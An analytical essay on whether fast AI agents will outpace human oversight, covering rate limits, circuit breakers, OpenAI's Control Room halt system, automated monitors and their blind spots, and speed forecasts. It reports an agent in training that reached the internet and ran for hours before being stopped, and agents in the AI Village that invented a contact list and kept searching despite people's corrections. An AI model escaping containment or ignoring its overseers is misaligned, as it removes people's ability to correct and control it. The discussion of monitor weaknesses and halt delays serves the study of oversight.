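Even the fastest of these medians is above one second, so Moltbook's agents have not crossed the reaction threshold in the routine sense. A reply in 4.55 seconds is about what a language model could manage, since it could write roughly 150 words in that time if it waited 1.6 seconds for the first token and then wrote at 68 tokens a second. But Eziz's figure mostly reflects casual communities, which produced about 97% of the replies. In technical communities the median was 104 seconds.

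Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among the 100 most active agents still posting near the end, 26% of the gaps between one action and the next were under a second. The busiest had a median gap of 12 milliseconds, too short for a model writing 68 tokens a second to complete a single token. They reasonably conclude that scripts were submitting material in batches. The gaps are also between an agent's own actions, so they don't show agents reacting to one another.

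The quick first comments don't require quick agents either. Most agents reach Moltbook through a program that wakes them every 30 minutes by default to check the site. With 15,000 active agents, the number Zerhoudi and colleagues give for early February, about eight would check the site each second, so one of them would soon see a new post. But two particular agents conversing on that schedule could each wait up to half an hour for the other's next turn.

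In 86% of the threads that had any comments, no comment received a reply, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. Over time, agents began to post faster than other agents responded. Up to February 8, 81% of posts had at least one comment, but over the full 40 days the share was 40%.

Moltbook's agents have almost nothing to gain from speed, since answering first earns them no money and wins them no auctions. Their pace comes from the instructions they download from the site. When the operator redesigned those instructions after March 1, daily posts fell by half, though the models could write as fast as before.

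## Will laws, firms and designers hold agents to human speed?

The effect of Moltbook's new instructions suggests that speed is partly a choice. The people who run agents, or the platforms where agents meet, can slow them down by requiring a person's approval, capping what an agent does or spends, removing the reward for being first, or halting everything when something looks wrong. Who will use each measure depends largely on what they would give up by doing so.

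### Approvals and limits

Requiring approval before every consequential action can keep agents below the intervention threshold, but it takes many reviewers. The 950 agents in the earlier example could take 342,000 actions an hour. At two minutes per check, approving all of them would take 11,400 reviewers. Approving only the 0.8% that are irreversible would still take about 91.

A company can instead limit its agents' pace to what its reviewers can handle. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Approval fatigue is then less likely to hide the overload, but the agents spend more time idle.

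Rate limits are less burdensome because nobody has to review anything. In the earlier pricing example, two shops' programs made about 90 price cuts in less than a second. If each program could change its price only once a minute, the same cuts would take about 45 minutes, long enough for the language models to review sales nine times. But each shop would be slower to respond when its costs changed.

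A spending limit caps the loss however fast an agent acts. An agent with a budget of $500 a day might waste it all in a second, but it can't waste more than that in a day. The limit has to cover all of an owner's agents together, since a thousand agents with $500 each could lose $500,000. Reid and colleagues also list limits on how many helper agents can run at once and how many requests they can make, and expiry times so that helpers don't keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

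### Taking away the reward for being first

These limits still leave agents a reason to race wherever the first to respond gets the deal. A batch auction removes most of that reason by collecting orders for a fixed period and then executing them together at a single price, regardless of which arrived first. Many stock exchanges open and close the day with such an auction but trade continuously in between.

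Suppose news raises the value of a share from $100 to $100.10 while somebody's offer to sell at $100 is still standing. In continuous trading, a program that reacts in 10 microseconds buys the share before one that needs 20, and gains 10 cents. The slower firm therefore has a reason to buy faster equipment. If the exchange holds an auction every second, both orders almost always land in the same batch. The two firms then have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10 and gives most of the gain to the seller. Speed matters only if the news comes so late that one program can still join the batch and the other can't:

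> chance that speed decides = difference in response times ÷ length of the batch

In this example, the chance is one in 100,000. Language-model agents would need much longer batches because their response times differ by seconds. If one agent takes two seconds and another takes eight, speed would still decide 60% of ten-second auctions, but only 1% of ten-minute ones. People buying concert tickets could probably accept a ten-minute wait, but an engineer trying to fix a broken service could not. If only one exchange introduces batches, it may also lose customers to competitors that offer an immediate price.

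A fixed delay is simpler but does less. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) describes how US regulators let an exchange delay orders by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. If a delay is the same for everyone, the fastest trader still comes first. The delay reduces that trader's advantage only if something is exempt, such as the exchange's own updates to out-of-date prices. Johnson, who also worked on the study of ultrafast crashes, thought the regulators' aim of making trading fairer was reasonable but wrote that nobody knew how the delay would affect the market as a whole.

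Johnson was particularly concerned that delays can bunch together. During half a second of trading in the shares of Suncor, an energy company, late reports of earlier trades reached the market in three bunches. The price changed slope a few milliseconds after the first bunch, swung widely after the second and collapsed after the third. Johnson attributes this to programs that relied on the slower reports, mistook each bunch for a burst of new activity and responded with orders of their own. The example covers only one stock for half a second, before the exchange introduced its coil. It shows how delays could cause trouble, but it doesn't test whether the coil's deliberate delay did.

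Agents could run into the same problem. Reid and colleagues describe shoppers' agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer at once. The insurer raises its price in response, so the agents all move on to the next one. Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. That would give insurers time to respond, but if every agent waited equally long, they would still all switch at once. Varying the delay from agent to agent would spread the switches out.

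### Automatic halts

Stock markets also have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. Except near the end of the day, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Individual shares have price bands, typically 5% either side of the recent average for large companies. Exchanges immediately block trades outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that share for five minutes.

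The band works at machine speed without human judgment, and the pause gives people time to find out what is happening. Agents that trade or set prices could have both safeguards. A 5% band would have caught the 14% crash that took 25 milliseconds, but many of the ultrafast crashes were much smaller and would have stayed inside it.

A badly designed halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that traders had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a second halt locked them in. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. For halts that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger levels secret so that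 agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might also discourage a rush, but honest participants would find it harder to plan for a halt.

### What fits into 35 seconds

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a circuit breaker for language models. When monitoring software flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks its permission and refuses. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system keeps recent permissions in a cache. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests by default.

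OpenAI described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports the same 35-second limit and adds that training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The table shows what could happen in 35 seconds, using speeds and examples from earlier sections.

| Activity | Amount in 35 seconds |
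| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writes at standard speed | 1,890 tokens, or six minutes of reading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writes on Ultrafast | 26,250 tokens, or 83 minutes of reading |
| Two Ultrafast agents negotiate without reasoning | Four complete ten-message negotiations |
| The decision model Jev makes one choice after another | About 97 decisions |
| 950 agents each act every ten seconds | About 3,300 actions, 27 of them irreversible |
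| A program changes a price 100 times a second | 3,500 price changes |

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so most of these examples illustrate what a similar halt would allow elsewhere. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system that has its own way to shut models down.

A halt time of 35 seconds helps only once a person or program orders the halt. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI reached the internet. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and someone at OpenAI acknowledged it within three more minutes. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, so staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a 35-second halt, the agent would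 have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about 162.

Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Any payments it made still stand, and a fast program it set up earlier has to be stopped separately. Some tasks also can't be stopped safely partway through. If an agent is halted after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, the traveller has nowhere to stay.

### What the law requires

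*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring. Companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The system's design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

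Article 14 sets no time limit. One could read "effectively overseen" as an indirect speed limit, because people can hardly oversee actions that take effect before anyone can understand them. But the article also makes the oversight duty proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context. A company could argue that automatic limits and a stop button are enough, and regulators or courts would have to decide.

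One provision does hold systems to human speed. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, its user may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Even after these dates, most agents that shop, trade or bid for advertising will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

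American proposals have focused on emergency powers. Stan reported in September that a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill that would leave control of the off switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told state officials to pursue a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

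Stan also reports that experts doubt such switches would work, because large models run in many data centres, which engineers design to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. Even a working switch would do little to slow agents' ordinary interactions, since nobody would use it to slow down a price negotiation.

### When agents have different owners

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute organise their report by how much control the agents' owners share. A company that owns every agent in a system can impose any of these limits itself. In a marketplace where several companies have agreed to common rules, each company can slow only its own agents, and everything else depends on the contract and the platform. On the open internet, no authority binds everyone, so common limits depend on voluntary standards.

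A shared marketplace has tools that no single agent's owner has. Its contract can let either side cancel a large deal within a set period. It can also watch for many agents making the same move at once, which individual owners can't see, and respond by first slowing requests and then pausing them.

Cancellation periods look especially useful, because they give owners time to object however fast their agents negotiate. But they disadvantage whichever side needs certainty. For example, a supplier that gives a buyer 24 hours to cancel must either delay production for a day or risk making something the buyer no longer wants. Reid and colleagues also warn that disputes over such deals would still move at human speed.

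They offer these controls only as options. Their comparison with stock-market circuit breakers is reasonable, but markets have one obvious number to watch, the price. The operators of a platform where agents arrange repairs, deliveries and refunds would first have to decide what to measure.

In practice, companies hold agents back in more ordinary ways. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely design their agents to work together. Agents that deal with the public mostly have narrow jobs and strict limits, because mistakes could damage the company's reputation or break regulations. Many of the more ambitious agents never get past experiments, because the company's risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list.

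Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Consumers can give an agent broad powers without going through an approval process. Interactions may therefore speed up first among consumers, whose agents are starting to use services that companies built for people.

### Who gains from removing the pause?

A firm that slows down alone can lose business. If only one of the two shops limits itself to one price change a minute, its rival can undercut it within 10 milliseconds and stay cheaper for almost the whole minute. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that when agents share resources, an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to those whose agents don't. They conclude that the shared rules have to enforce restraint.

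Mistakes push the other way. An owner who cares only about money should keep a check as long as:

> chance that the check catches an error × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of waiting

If an employee paid $60 an hour spends two minutes checking a purchase, the check costs $2. If checks catch an error in one purchase out of a thousand, they pay for themselves when the average error would cost more than $2,000. If waiting for the check also loses the company an average of $5 per purchase in missed deals, the average error would have to cost more than $7,000. By this reasoning, competition will lead companies to drop checks on small, urgent purchases long before they drop them on large ones.

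An agent's owner has less reason to check its work if other people, such as customers, bear the losses from its mistakes. Making the owner liable means the owner has to take those losses into account. Nobody can dismiss or fine an agent in any meaningful way, so responsibility has to rest with a person or a company. Some harms even benefit the owner. If several shops' agents learn that high prices are profitable as long as nobody undercuts, as Reid and colleagues describe, the shops gain at their customers' expense.

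Fraud is another reason to keep a delay, because thieves gain most from payments that are instant and final. Banks already hold some suspicious transfers for this reason. Customers may also refuse to let an agent spend their money unless they can cancel its purchases, so a company could win business by offering a pause. These pressures are plausible, but there is much less evidence about their strength than about the demand for speed.

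### Can automated monitors replace human reviewers?

Software can check agents far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this covers internal research and that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. A person would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens, which would cost over $3,100 at $60 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a million tokens for $20, so monitoring them would cost about $4 at the 20% rate. Prices are only a rough guide to computing costs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

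Monitors can also read everything, keep pace with the agents and work all night without tiring. Their weakness is false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 342,000 actions that 950 agents take in an hour is harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions. It would raise about 342 false alarms an hour and at most three or four real ones. A person who spends two minutes on each alarm could check only 30 an hour.

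This is a good reason to build monitoring in stages, as OpenAI does. If a slower, more thorough second monitor dismissed 95% of the false alarms, about 17 would remain. One person could review those and the real alarms in about 40 minutes. The second monitor might also dismiss some real alarms, so its owner has to choose how many missed problems to accept in exchange for fewer alarms to review.

Monitors may also share the blind spots of the agents they check. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The tests didn't involve monitoring, but a monitor built on a model similar to the agent's could plausibly accept the agent's mistakes.

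Using models from different companies helps only to a degree. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file named after the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents, from more than one company, looked for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each wasted over eight hours before a person ended the search. The agents were working together and weren't assigned to check one another, so a dedicated monitor might have done better. But it would have had to check whether the list existed, as the people did, rather than rely on what the agents believed.

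Monitors can therefore check every action, which people can't do at this speed. People would still have to decide what the agents may do, which harms justify a halt, who answers for a mistake, and whether to restart the agents after a halt. They can take their time over the restart decision if the halt has left everything in a safe state.

Planting errors can show how many mistakes a human supervisor catches, and the same test would work for monitors. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, even where software could make them, so that people stay in practice.

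## When will each threshold be crossed?

Forecasters usually give a model's speed as a multiple of human thinking speed. They disagree about how fast people think, so their forecasts are easier to check in tokens per second.

### What forecasters expected

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, June 2023) gives a median forecast of 42 tokens a second for the leading language model of 2030. That is five times human thinking speed, which Steinhardt took to be 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second. The middle half of the forecast runs from about 4 to 169 tokens a second.

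Leading models wrote 34 to 68 tokens a second at standard speed in 2026, matching the median forecast four years early. The human baseline is less certain, because 380 words a minute is an estimate of how fast people think in clipped phrases. If those phrases are expanded into full sentences, the estimate in the same research rises to about 4,200 words a minute, and 42 tokens a second is less than half of that.

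Steinhardt also expected that owners could make a model k² times as fast if they accepted 1/k of its total output. With k = 5, the model would go from 5 to 125 times human speed, about 1,050 tokens a second, and each token would cost five times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode reaches up to 750 tokens a second, about 70% of that speed. OpenAI achieved this with a different kind of chip. Steinhardt expected the gain to come from spreading a model over many more GPUs, which the communication delays that Erdil analysed make much harder.

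Steinhardt estimated that the hardware used to train the 2030 model could run 1.5 million copies of it at human speed. By the same trade-off, it could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed but only about 2,400 at 125 times. In Steinhardt's example, 360,000 copies each do a year's work in three days. That fits within the total computation used for training, but running them all at once would take about 150 times as many chips as training did.

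*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is more aggressive. In March 2027 its fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model at 30 times human speed, and later 300,000 at 50 times. Human speed here is 10 words a second, so these are 400 and 667 tokens a second. A supplement, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, has lower speeds and more copies:

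| Period | Copies | Tokens a second for each copy | Model size (weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

These figures assume that the company has thousands of specially designed chips, each with the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster speed assumes no delay in communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of serving costs to 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per pass. At one token per pass, that delay would cut the speed from 1,350 tokens a second to about 175. Drafting several tokens per pass could recover some of the lost speed, and better chips could shorten the delay.

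The speeds look realistic, since Ultrafast already offers them to some customers. The number of copies is harder to check, because companies don't publish how many they run. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce up to 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion weights per token. If output falls in proportion to the weights used, a model using 10 trillion per token would produce about 64 million tokens a second on the same chips. The *Compute Forecast* has one company's research agents producing 69 million tokens a second in early 2027. Running that many agents is plausible with a mid-sized model, but with one as large as the forecast assumes, it would take a very large share of the world's chips.

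### What the November 2026 update changes

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November, the group expected much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

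These forecasts cover what agents will be able to do, and a model can become a better researcher without writing faster. Moving the early-2027 date for 230 tokens a second five months earlier would put it in September 2026, while a 75% pace would put it in about October 2027. Neither shift has much basis, because reaching that speed depends on designing and manufacturing chips.

The update matters more for how many agents companies run and how long they leave them unsupervised. A company whose agents can replace researchers has good reason to run more agents. Even so, the *Compute Forecast* projects that the company will use only 6% of its computing power to run them, since a larger share would leave too little for their experiments.

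### Reading: who still looks at the output?

By April 2023, a single model could already write faster than a person reads. Steinhardt reports tests from that month in which GPT-4 wrote 8.2 tokens a second and GPT-3.5 wrote 27, while a person reads 5.3. It is still unclear how often nobody reads what models write.

Meta's agents, like Anthropic's, write more than the company's staff can read. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If models read 25 tokens for every one they write, they wrote about a million tokens per employee per day, more than six times what a person could read in a full working day. An employee who read for an hour a day would get through less than 2% of them.

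Some companies still release nothing until a person has read it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved, so companies got more code but no more finished software. Those companies' agents may well have crossed the reading threshold, but the unread code waits for review instead of reaching customers.

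### Reaction: how fast is fast enough?

To answer within a second, a model has to fit both the wait for its first token and the writing into that second:

> tokens per second needed = tokens written ÷ (1 − seconds until the first token)

| Wait for the first token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 56 | 222 | 1,111 |
| 0.35 s | 77 | 308 | 1,538 |
| 0.5 s | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
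| 0.8 s | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 s or more | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Reasoning counts towards the total, so the last column also covers a 50-token answer after 950 tokens of reasoning.

The 0.35 seconds is the wait for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the shortest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July 2026. Mercury 2 generated tokens fastest in the same comparison, at 939 a second. A service with both that wait and that speed could deliver 200 tokens in 0.56 seconds, but 1,000 tokens would take 1.4 seconds.

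Leading models are further from answering within a second, mainly because of the wait before they start writing. GPT-6 Astra's shortest listed wait is 2.46 seconds, so it can't answer within a second however fast it writes. At Sol's standard 54 tokens a second, a 50-token reply leaves only 0.07 seconds for everything else. On Ultrafast, a 200-token reply leaves 0.73 seconds, so answering within a second is feasible if the model doesn't reason first.

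Decision models avoid most of this calculation because they don't write a reply. A domain that adopts them could cross the reaction threshold even if writing speed doesn't improve further.

### Intervention: why the chain matters more

Agents cross the intervention threshold when:

> number of steps × time per step < time to notice + time to understand + time to stop

Tokens per second affect only part of one quantity, the time per step. Moving from standard speed to Ultrafast made Sol 5.6 times as fast on office tasks. The other quantities vary far more. A chain can have one step or thousands, and people may take anywhere from a minute to a day to notice a problem.

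| Steps before the harm is done | At 10 seconds a step | At 1 second a step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

If people need an hour to detect and stop the agents, they can stop the longest chain at the slower speed, but not when the agents run ten times as fast. The two shorter chains finish within the hour at either speed. If an automatic monitor can respond within a minute, it can stop all three chains at the slower speed and the two longer ones at the faster speed.

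Problems can also go unnoticed for longer as agents become more capable, because their owners check on them less often. Steinhardt guessed that the 2030 model would do several days of human work before it needed correcting, which would take several hours at five times human speed. If an owner checks every four hours, a problem that arises at a random moment goes unseen for two hours on average. At ten seconds a step, an agent takes 720 steps in that time. If the November forecasts are right, the intervention threshold could therefore be crossed sooner even if models never write any faster.

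### Three scenarios

The author calculated the scenarios below, counting from December 2026, and chose the assumptions by judgement. The scenarios use different domains because the thresholds matter in different kinds of work.

The reading row is for an office worker whose agents now write 15,000 tokens a day, a tenth of what the worker could read in eight hours. Price is unlikely to stop the agents from writing as much as the worker could read. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so writing 152,000 tokens a day costs $7.60. If the agents also read 25 times as many tokens as they write, that adds at most $38 a day, and less if the service reuses stored results.

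The reaction row is for agents that exchange 200-token messages half a second apart. They need 400 tokens a second without reasoning, and at 750 they can also use 175 tokens for reasoning before each message. The scenarios assume that tokens generated at 750 a second cost ten times the standard price, which is a guess. Steinhardt's rule implies that Ultrafast's fourteenfold speedup multiplies the price by about four, while the two extremes in the *Compute Forecast* imply a multiple of about fifteen for a thirtyfold speedup.

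Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Buyers can use that saving for speed, or for better models and lower bills. The time until 750 tokens a second costs what standard speed costs today is then:

> years = log(price premium) ÷ (share of the saving spent on speed × log(yearly fall in price))

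| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in what the worker's agents write | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Yearly fall in price for the same ability | Fivefold | Fivefold | Fivefold |
| Share of that saving spent on speed | None | Half | All |
| Typical serving speed | Stays near 54 tokens a second | 750 by October 2029 | 750 by May 2028 |
| Reasoning before a routine message | 1,000 tokens | Up to 175 tokens | None |
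| Approval of reversible steps and small purchases | Stays | Ends in late 2028 | Ends in late 2027 |
| **Reading threshold** | Mid-2032 | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |
| **Reaction threshold** | Not crossed | October 2029 | May 2028 |
| **Intervention threshold** | Not crossed | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |

The approval rule shifts a date more than any other assumption. The intervention dates are the assumed dates on which owners stop approving these actions. As long as owners keep the rule, agents cannot cross the intervention threshold, however fast they write. Once owners drop it, today's standard speed is enough, since even the slowest version of the ten-message negotiation takes under four minutes.

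The date for the reaction threshold depends most on how buyers use their savings. In the middle scenario, spending a quarter of the saving on speed instead of half delays the date from October 2029 to August 2032. Lowering the premium from ten to four brings it forward to August 2028, and a tenfold yearly fall in price brings it forward to December 2028. If agents reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each message, they would need 2,400 tokens a second, so 750 would no longer be enough. If the wait were longer than a second, they could not cross the threshold at all.

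The slow scenario has the best support so far for leading models' reaction times, because standard speeds hardly rose between 2024 and 2026 while the models improved a great deal. For the reading threshold, evidence from Anthropic and Meta suggests that the slow scenario is too cautious, at least at technology companies.

No known physical limit rules out the fast scenario. *LLMs can be faster*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that circuits switch far faster than neurons and that no law of nature ties a human-level AI to human speed. It compares such an AI to a virtual-reality headset, which redraws a whole scene every 10 milliseconds. This is a good argument about what engineers could build, but it doesn't show that many buyers will pay for that speed.

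### What could push the dates back

Chips may stay scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in 18 months. Providers would then have reason to put more users in each batch, which slows the output each user gets. The demand figures are rough. Epoch AI also expects everyday users to move to smaller models in a shortage. These usually write faster, so a shortage could slow the most capable agents while speeding up ordinary ones.

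Longer reasoning can also cancel out the gains from faster chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. If a model generates tokens ten times as fast but uses ten times as many to reason, its reply comes no sooner. The trend toward longer reasoning may not last, though, since GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor on a set of coding tasks.

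Harris points out that faster writing shortens the time between tool calls but not the calls themselves. If the first token takes half a second, a half-second database query uses up the rest of the second. Tool delays protect people's ability to intervene much less, because a chain of slow calls can still finish before anyone notices it.

Finally, many buyers may prefer a cheaper service to a faster one. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models have about nine tenths of a flagship model's capability and cost a sixth as much. Fast mode doubles the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that rate a flagship model in fast mode costs twelve times as much as a mid-tier model at standard speed. OpenAI presents faster Sol as suited to complex work "when the premium is justified". A preference for cheap models would delay the reaction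 threshold but bring the reading threshold closer, because a buyer could run six mid-tier agents for the price of one flagship agent.
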